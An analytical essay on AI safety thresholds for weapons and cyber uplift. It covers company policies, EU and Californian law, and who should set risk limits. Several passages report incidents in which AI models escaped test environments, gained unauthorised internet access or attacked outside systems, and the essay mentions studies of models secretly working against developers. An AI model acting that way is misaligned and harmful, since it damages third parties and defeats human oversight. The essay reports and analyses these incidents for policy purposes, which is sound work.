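In May 2026, Anthropic revised its definition of the CB-2 threshold. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* describes the earlier definition as focused on helping moderately resourced teams with expert support. Under the new one, the test is whether the model can replace world-leading expertise from beginning to end. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the phrase "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" sounds much closer to the earlier definition than to the new one, so the change may have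 been more than a clarification.

Being below CB-2 also made only a limited difference. If Mythos 5 had crossed that threshold, the policy would have called for protections against a wider range of uses, study of the most worrying routes to a weapon, and recommendations to policymakers, but it would not have required Anthropic to stop development. Anthropic recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry, including protections that would probably defeat even well-resourced attackers, but does not promise to meet it unilaterally.

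When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, its policy had replaced safety levels with arguments about risk as the main test. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months, not with every model. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis if a new public model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. This avoids repeating the same assessment for every small release, but it also makes it harder to say which model crossed a threshold and when, especially if many small improvements together have a large effect.

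### Cyber attack and the first Critical model

OpenAI's thresholds for cyber attack also depend as much on new capabilities as on added help. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or carry out a novel attack given only a general goal. For a model at High, OpenAI requires safeguards against malicious users before outside release and against the model's own misconduct before large-scale internal use.

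The same commentary that questioned OpenAI's biological threshold also called its High threshold for cyber vague. It warned that models might greatly increase what human attackers can do before the models can automate an entire operation. A team that used a model to attack ten times as many targets could still have to supervise every attack. The model would then help a great deal without clearly meeting a test based on automation.

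In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. Later that month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited the evidence about Astra and the Hugging Face incident as reasons to strengthen the company's safeguards throughout training.

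The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that OpenAI had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and put its largest training run on hold. OpenAI admitted that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped. It made closer monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which added about 20% to their computing costs.

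On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold because it could discover and exploit unknown flaws on its own, given the right tools and access. OpenAI began releasing the model that month as GPT-6 Astra, with limits on who could use its most advanced cyber capabilities.

The release did not necessarily break the 2025 policy, because OpenAI had promised to halt development only until it had specified safeguards good enough for a Critical model. But it hadn't written that standard in advance. It had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, yet Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was still in progress on 18 August. By then OpenAI already had evidence that Astra might have crossed the Critical threshold.

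This weakens one of the main reasons for having a threshold, which is to decide on the response before a valuable model depends on it. Crossing the threshold still had consequences, including a pause, more expensive monitoring and restricted access. But the company decided which safeguards were sufficient while it was preparing to sell the model. An outside body could have approved the standard before the model crossed the threshold, or at least before its release.

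### Why defenders change the limit for cyber attack

A limit for cyber attacks may reasonably allow more help than one for biological weapons, because defenders can often use the same help. A model that finds a software flaw can also suggest a repair. Once maintainers publish the repair and users install it, attackers can no longer exploit the flaw. OpenAI calls the present a "defender's window", a possibly brief period in which defenders can gain an advantage if they get access to advanced models and act quickly.

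This supports releasing a model in stages. Suppose a model can find 1,000 unknown flaws, and defenders use it for a month before anyone else does. If they repair 90%, attackers who later get an equally good model will find the remaining 100. That is a large improvement, but an attacker may need only one flaw in the right system. The number of repairs therefore matters less than whether the operators of critical systems have installed them.

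Anthropic is shortening its disclosure deadlines because it doubts that software flaws will stay secret for long. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that from January 2027, Anthropic will wait 30 days instead of 90 before publicly disclosing serious flaws it has reported to software makers, and 45 days for others. It now sees different models finding the same flaws more often, so a defender can't assume that an attacker will need months to find a flaw too.

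Some repairs will still take longer, and Anthropic makes exceptions for critical infrastructure, other software that is difficult to update, and flaws in the protocols the internet runs on. It also holds reports of serious flaws that have gone undisclosed for more than 90 days. The usual argument about quick patches is little reassurance to a hospital or power company that can't easily update its equipment.

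Defending against a biological attack is slower than defending against a cyber attack at almost every step. Scientists may understand a new disease quickly, but they still have to test a treatment or vaccine, manufacture it and distribute it to people who may already be ill. A software company can sometimes send a fix to millions of machines in a day. Small cyber attacks also happen often enough to warn of larger ones, whereas the first successful attack with a contagious agent could be a catastrophe.

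The commentary on OpenAI's framework is more optimistic about both dangers. It suggests that if a company offers a model only through its own service, people will probably notice small-scale misuse before large-scale misuse, and the company can then withdraw the model. This argument is persuasive for repeated phishing or theft but much less so for a single biological attack, and it doesn't apply to open-weight models in either case.

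A cyber threshold should depend partly on how quickly the most important systems can be repaired. For ordinary software, a developer might release a capability after giving defenders a head start. For power grids and hospitals, it should restrict the strongest functions until there is evidence that the repairs are in use. Developers can't distinguish between these cases by looking only at the rise in attackers' success rate, because it measures how much the model helps attackers but not how much it helps defenders.

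### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

A threshold constrains a developer only if the developer is willing to accept the consequences of crossing it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that would keep the risks acceptable. In February 2026, Anthropic stopped treating this commitment as unconditional. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of what other developers do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

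Anthropic's main reason was that one company can't control the total risk. If it paused while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace of AI development, and Anthropic would lose some of its ability to do safety research and influence policy. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic also blamed the ambiguity of its tests and a political climate that favoured competitiveness over regulation. It said some of the protections it had planned for more capable models might be impossible without outside help, citing RAND's judgement that the highest level of security for model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic could have kept its pledge by redefining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their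 purpose.

Anthropic has kept part of its old commitment in a narrower form. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of its competitors with a "highly capable" model, it promises to delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The delay ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The policy defines "highly capable" by a model's ability to automate AI research, so a model that crossed CB-2 but not the research threshold would not trigger this promise.

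Transformer, a publication about AI policy, headlined its article on the change "The end of voluntary pauses". The obvious criticism is that Anthropic removed the promise just as it was becoming hard to keep. Anthropic says the earlier policy forced it to build stronger protections, because it could not release certain models without them. Public goals put less pressure on a company than a condition for release does. Rivals can also use Anthropic's reasoning, and if every company refuses to stop unless the others do, none will stop first.

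Anthropic's argument is strongest where a pause by one company would achieve little. It is weakest where safeguards are available but expensive, because a company can keep its classifiers on, or delay a release until outsiders have tested them, without an international agreement. A better revision would have kept unconditional promises for protections that one company can provide and made only the rest depend on what competitors do. The plan to maintain Level 3 protections partly does this, but Anthropic gives no equivalent guarantee for the stricter standard it recommends at CB-2.

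Under the new policy, if Anthropic justifies going ahead partly because other companies' models already pose a high risk, it must explain the comparison and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report if the comparison plays a major part. Anthropic also promises to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from competitors' models.

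OpenAI hasn't made the same change, but since 2025 its policy has said it may reduce its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must first judge that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, then announce the reduction publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. These conditions slow a race to weaken safeguards but don't prevent one, because each company could stay slightly more careful than the worst competitor while the whole industry became less careful.

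Companies still paused voluntarily after Anthropic's revision. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reported that OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days after one gained limited internet access during training on 20 September. OpenAI has built a control that can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Loss of control and doubtful alignment prompted these decisions, so they don't show that a company would pause because a model gave someone too much help making a weapon.

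OpenAI has also begun to formalise the decision to continue training. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would become safety cases, which are full arguments supported by evidence, like those used for aircraft and nuclear power. OpenAI admitted that it could not yet make them as rigorous as those industries do.

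In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators, including Apollo Research and METR as well as Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they will get access to internal models and systems and will study alignment, monitoring and whether a model could secretly work against its developers. None of the listed projects measures help with chemical or biological weapons, so this first phase won't give outsiders a way to check OpenAI's High threshold for those dangers.

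InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported on 1 December that OpenAI's leaders wanted companies to share limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Each time a model was about to pass a limit, its developer would have to prove that it had adequate safeguards. The first limit would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. Anthropic had delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, and said the decision was unrelated to security incidents.

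OpenAI suggests basing the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that different laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that the measure misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity also doesn't show whether a novice can make a weapon, so it could at most identify models that need an uplift trial. OpenAI calculated its published figures with internal code that outsiders can't check, and its proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.

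## Putting the threshold into law

Neither the European Union nor California has set a number for how much a model may help an attacker. Both leave large developers to choose and explain their own thresholds, and officials in both can fine developers that break the rules. They differ on whether a developer must leave a margin of safety and what it must do when a model crosses a threshold.

### Banned uses and systemic risk in Europe

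In the EU's AI Act, "unacceptable risk" is the usual name for uses of AI that Article 5 bans, such as scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) describes the newest ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026. It prohibits the sale or use in the EU of AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

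European law treats help with weapons as a "systemic risk", meaning a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and could spread widely and significantly affect the EU market. A developer may sell such a model if it assesses and reduces the risk. The maximum fine for failing to do so is lower than for a banned use, at 3% of turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that is €300 million rather than €700 million. European law therefore does not class a model as an "unacceptable risk" for exceeding the Berkeley limit, although Raman and colleagues would call it "intolerable".

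The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code on these risks expected the rules to cover about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warn that hundreds of models could exceed the threshold within a few years, and suggest that the Commission raise it or add capability tests.

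### What the European code requires

Developers can show they meet their duties by following the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The code is voluntary, and following it isn't conclusive proof of compliance. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it.

Every signatory must assess four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation. The entry on CBRN weapons covers accidents as well as attacks. It includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" and "significantly increasing the potential impact achieved", at any point from a weapon's design to its use. The second phrase extends the entry to skilled attackers, who may face few barriers but could do more damage with a model's help.

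This wording identifies a danger that developers must assess, but it doesn't work as a threshold. A developer can still sell a model that significantly lowers barriers if it judges the remaining risk acceptable, and the wording doesn't quantify "significantly".

The developer sets the limits. For each of the four risks, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, and it may add estimates of risk or other measures. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. The developer must also describe in advance what protections each tier would require, and estimate when its models will reach the next one.

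The three Berkeley levels could serve as tiers for a model below the severe level, but so could a scheme whose first tier starts at a rise of 60 points. The word "measurable" should at least rule out some of the vaguer company thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies on how well they define the risk they will accept, and none reached 25%. Many of their thresholds relied on words such as "severe" without any condition an outsider could measure.

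The code does require a margin of safety. The margin has to be "appropriate" and allow for three problems:

- a model may improve after the assessment
- tests may fail to draw out everything it can do
- attackers may get round its safeguards or switch them off

The first two correspond to allowances an evaluator could subtract from the severe level. The third is necessary because the code lets a developer count its safeguards when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has no minimum size, so a developer could call 2 points appropriate, and officials would have to show why it wasn't.

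Developers must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they may do so in words such as "moderate" or "unlikely". Such estimates can't be checked against a numerical limit like HSE's 1 in 5,000 per year. The code lists uplift trials among its examples of suitable tests, but developers may choose other methods.

If the risk is unacceptable, or will foreseeably become unacceptable soon, the developer must reduce it before going ahead. The developer may have to keep the model off the market, or restrict, withdraw or recall it, and must then add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

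### How much freedom the code leaves

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers decide how much risk is acceptable but must do so in advance. In its view, this stops them from adjusting their tolerance just before a release. This protection is limited, because a developer may finalise its framework as late as two weeks before a model goes on sale and can revise it afterwards.

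A developer that revises its framework must explain each change in a log and give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, an unredacted copy of the new version within five business days. Officials could use such a log to examine a change like Anthropic's revision of its CB-2 threshold.

Before a release, the developer must also send the AI Office a report that explains why the risk is acceptable. The report must compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when testers have fully drawn out the model's abilities. It must describe the safety margin and the conditions under which the justification would fail, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Reed and colleagues found no sample questions in the public reports they examined, so officials should be able to check more than the public can.

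A developer can skip some of this work if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The new model must not score noticeably higher on relevant benchmarks, except for minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. The reference model must normally have gone through a full assessment, which makes it harder for small increases in risk to add up over a long series of models.

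However, a model can also serve as the reference if it was on the market before the code was published in July 2025 and there is no reasonable ground to think its risks are unacceptable. Claude Opus 4 was on the market by then, and its help had raised the scores of weapons-acquisition plans by 38 points. If Anthropic used it as the reference, a new model could qualify for the exemption while giving more help than the Berkeley limit allows.

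### What the Commission has done with its powers

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now request technical documents, evaluate models, demand corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, an Associated Press report, adds that officials may interview a company's staff and cut off the company's access to the EU market.

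The AI Office was adding 38 people when enforcement began. The experts who led the code's drafting had wanted a safety unit of 100 and 200 people in total to implement the Act. They also warned that nobody at the office was assigned to follow the latest developments in AI. A small staff may struggle to challenge a developer's claim that its tiers and margin are appropriate.

The office first used its powers on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes binding requests for information about safety, outside testing and the monitoring of models on the market. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate a model itself.

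In November, the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about models that had escaped from test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing.

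KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reported that the companies' replies arrived on 24 November and that there had been no penalties so far. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

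These inquiries concern models that attacked other organisations' systems, so they show little about how the Commission would treat a model that helped novices too much. They also raise the question of when the law begins to apply. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some legal experts think the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official said the rules wouldn't apply during testing unless a model got out and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. However, KultureGeek notes that Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce risks from the development of their models.

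When a developer's legal duties begin matters for weapons thresholds because a thief could steal a model before the developer sells it. If the duties begin only at sale, a company could keep a model on poorly protected computers without breaching those duties, even if the model would give an attacker severe uplift.

### American state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53, 2025) comes closer to describing how much help is too much. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. One way a model could do this is by providing "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon.

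The numbers refer to the size of the harm. HSE's limit for large accidents also starts at 50 deaths but adds a maximum probability. The Californian definition requires only that the risk be foreseeable and material. The law doesn't set a number for uplift either. "Expert-level assistance" describes the quality of the help rather than its result, so it isn't equivalent to the severe level, though it sounds similar. A model might give novices advice as good as an expert's, and they might still fail in the laboratory.

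SB 53 also sets a baseline by excluding information from a model if the public can get it in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). A developer therefore can't excuse its model by pointing out that a competitor's gives the same answers, which avoids the "boiling frog" problem. The law is less clear about a model that turns scattered public facts into a workable plan, since only the facts are public.

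The main duties in California's SB 53 apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. These companies must publish and follow a framework that explains how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The framework must cover models used only internally, so California avoids part of the European dispute about when the rules begin. But the law doesn't require a margin of safety or forbid a release above any particular level of uplift.

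*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. This gives companies a reason to promise little. A developer that promises to withhold any model with 25 points of uplift risks a fine if it releases one with 30, whereas a promise to "consider appropriate measures" is hard to violate. Most of the 12 companies in the study already used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, including whether to pause development.

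The fine is also small for the companies it covers. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, $1 million is 0.005% of that revenue, whereas the European maximum is 3%. Bad publicity may deter companies more, but only if outsiders can tell that a company broke a promise.

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a stricter rule, a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amended act takes effect in January 2027 and lets developers choose their own thresholds. The original test set no number for uplift, but it would have let a court consider whether the risk itself was too high, as well as whether the company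 had followed its own policy.

Federal rules for developers are mostly voluntary. Six technology companies signed a White House accord in September 2026 on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. Raman and colleagues also mention non-binding guidance on misuse from the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

### Who should draw the line

Raman and colleagues argue that companies shouldn't set the limits alone, because a company and the public may accept different amounts of risk. Countries also differ, since a rich country might recover from infrastructure damage that would be a catastrophe in a poorer one. In a later article for Tech Policy Press, they point out that food and drug manufacturers are not the sole judges of whether their products are safe. They don't consider industry bodies independent, since the leading developers provide nearly all the funding.

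To support this, Raman and colleagues cite *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a survey by Risto Uuk and colleagues. According to Raman and colleagues, 51–78% of the experts surveyed agreed that third parties needed to set intolerable-risk thresholds. In the survey, experts rated how well various measures would reduce different kinds of risk, and 62–87% thought outside audits before release would be effective, depending on the type of risk.

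The 51–78% range probably has the same explanation. If so, it measures how many experts thought such thresholds would work for each type of risk, not who they thought should choose them. The Tech Policy Press article is more cautious, reporting experts' comments that the thresholds' effectiveness might depend on legitimate third parties identifying them. The survey is good evidence that many experts favour outside involvement, but weak evidence that most would take the decision away from developers.

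There is a reasonable case for letting developers set the limits. They know their models best, have more specialists than most regulators, and can act faster. The experts behind the European code suggested reviewing it about every two years, whereas Anthropic issued five versions of its policy in under six months. Tests also go out of date quickly, and a law that had named Anthropic's computational biology tasks would have been obsolete within months.

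Another reason is that if a regulator published the exact questions behind a threshold, developers could train their models to do well or badly on them, and some details might help an attacker.

These are better arguments for letting developers design tests than for letting them decide how much risk the public should bear. Knowing how a model works doesn't give a company special insight into how many additional deaths are tolerable. Developers can also show secret tests to officials without publishing them, as the European code already allows. The UK's AI Security Institute has hired leading specialists from AI companies by paying well and recruiting quickly, so governments can get at least some of the expertise.

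A public authority could sensibly set the level of help, the baseline and the minimum margin, and check tests that developers propose. It could replace a test when models became too capable for it, without changing the level. In Europe, this might not need a new law. Signatories must interpret the code in line with AI Office guidance, so the office could use that guidance to recommend a 25-point tier and revise it as evidence improved. The guidance would carry less weight than a statute, but developers would have to explain why they had chosen a laxer number.

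### Making developers prove safety

Raman and colleagues want the law to go further and make developers prove that a model is safe. Regulators would first decide how severe a harm society will accept and how likely it may be. The developer would then present a safety case with its test results, its safeguards and an argument that the risk stays within those limits. Officials would need enough expertise to find weak points in the safety case, and the model could not go on sale unless they were convinced.

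This mainly changes who benefits from uncertainty. In the earlier example of a trial with 97 people in each group, a model passed a 25-point limit only if the measured rise was no more than about 12 points. That rule makes the developer prove that the model is under the limit. If officials instead had to prove that it was over, the whole confidence interval would have to be above 25 points, which requires a measured rise of at least about 38 points.

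| Measured rise | Officials must prove danger | Developer must prove safety |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | Release | Release |
| 20 points | Release | No release yet |
| 30 points | Release | No release yet |
| 40 points | No release | No release |

For any result between about 12 and 38 points, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Officials have an incentive to pay for a larger trial if they have to prove danger, and the developer does if it has to prove safety.

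Raman and colleagues admit that a safety case is difficult to write for a general-purpose model, because its many abilities may interact in unexpected ways. A small company might be unable to afford the trials, even if its model is harmless. Raman and colleagues hope the duty would encourage developers to release models in phases, so that each phase provides evidence for the next, but phased release works only for closed models.

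The European code adopts part of the proposal. A developer must justify its decision in writing before a release, but it doesn't have to wait for the AI Office to agree. SB 53 is further from the proposal because it mainly requires companies to publish their methods and follow them.

### One model under three rules

Suppose novices succeed at one stage of a biological attack 20% of the time with internet search and 50% with a new model that has no safeguards. Experts succeed 80% of the time. The company plans to offer the model only through its own service, with safeguards that stop nine attackers in ten. If the attackers who are stopped gain nothing, the average rise in novices' success rate falls from 30 percentage points to 3.

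Under the European code, the result depends on where the company sets its tiers. The model would fall short of a first tier starting at 40 points but reach one starting at 25, in which case the company would need the protections it described beforehand. Suppose the company has also decided that an average rise of up to 5 points is acceptable once safeguards are in place. The model meets that limit at 3 points, but the company must leave a margin in case the safeguards work less well than expected. If they stopped only eight attackers in ten, the average rise would be 6 points and the company could not go ahead. The result therefore also depends on the size of the margin, which the company chooses first and officials can challenge later.

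The company could argue that the model doesn't provide expert-level assistance under SB 53, because novices who use it still perform well below experts. Critics could reply that the model's advice is as good as an expert's. Either way, the company can release the model if it follows its published framework. Release would break the law if the framework ruled it out at 25 points of uplift, but not if the framework allowed it with strong safeguards.

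The Berkeley rule is clearer on the measurement, because 30 points is above its limit of 25. Raman and colleagues say that some thresholds should ignore safeguards, but don't list which ones. If the CBRN threshold is one of them, the company would have to reduce what the model itself can do before releasing it, for example by removing dangerous material from its training data. If safeguards count, somebody still has to decide whether stopping nine attackers in ten is enough.

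| | European code | SB 53 | Berkeley rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limit | Developer | Developer | An outside body, at about 25 points |
| Has the model crossed it? | Depends on the developer's tiers | Depends on the developer's framework | Yes |
| Do safeguards count? | Yes, with a margin in case they fail | Yes, if the framework allows it | No, on the strict reading |
| Can the company release the model? | Yes, if it can justify the remaining risk | Yes, if it follows its framework | No, on the strict reading |

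If the company wanted to publish the model's weights instead, the European result would probably change. Signatories must take their release plans into account and use safeguards that can withstand fine-tuning. Users of an open-weight model could remove most safeguards, which would bring the rise back towards 30 points, far above the company's limit of 5. The Berkeley rule would forbid the release on either reading. Under SB 53, the outcome would still depend on the company's own framework.
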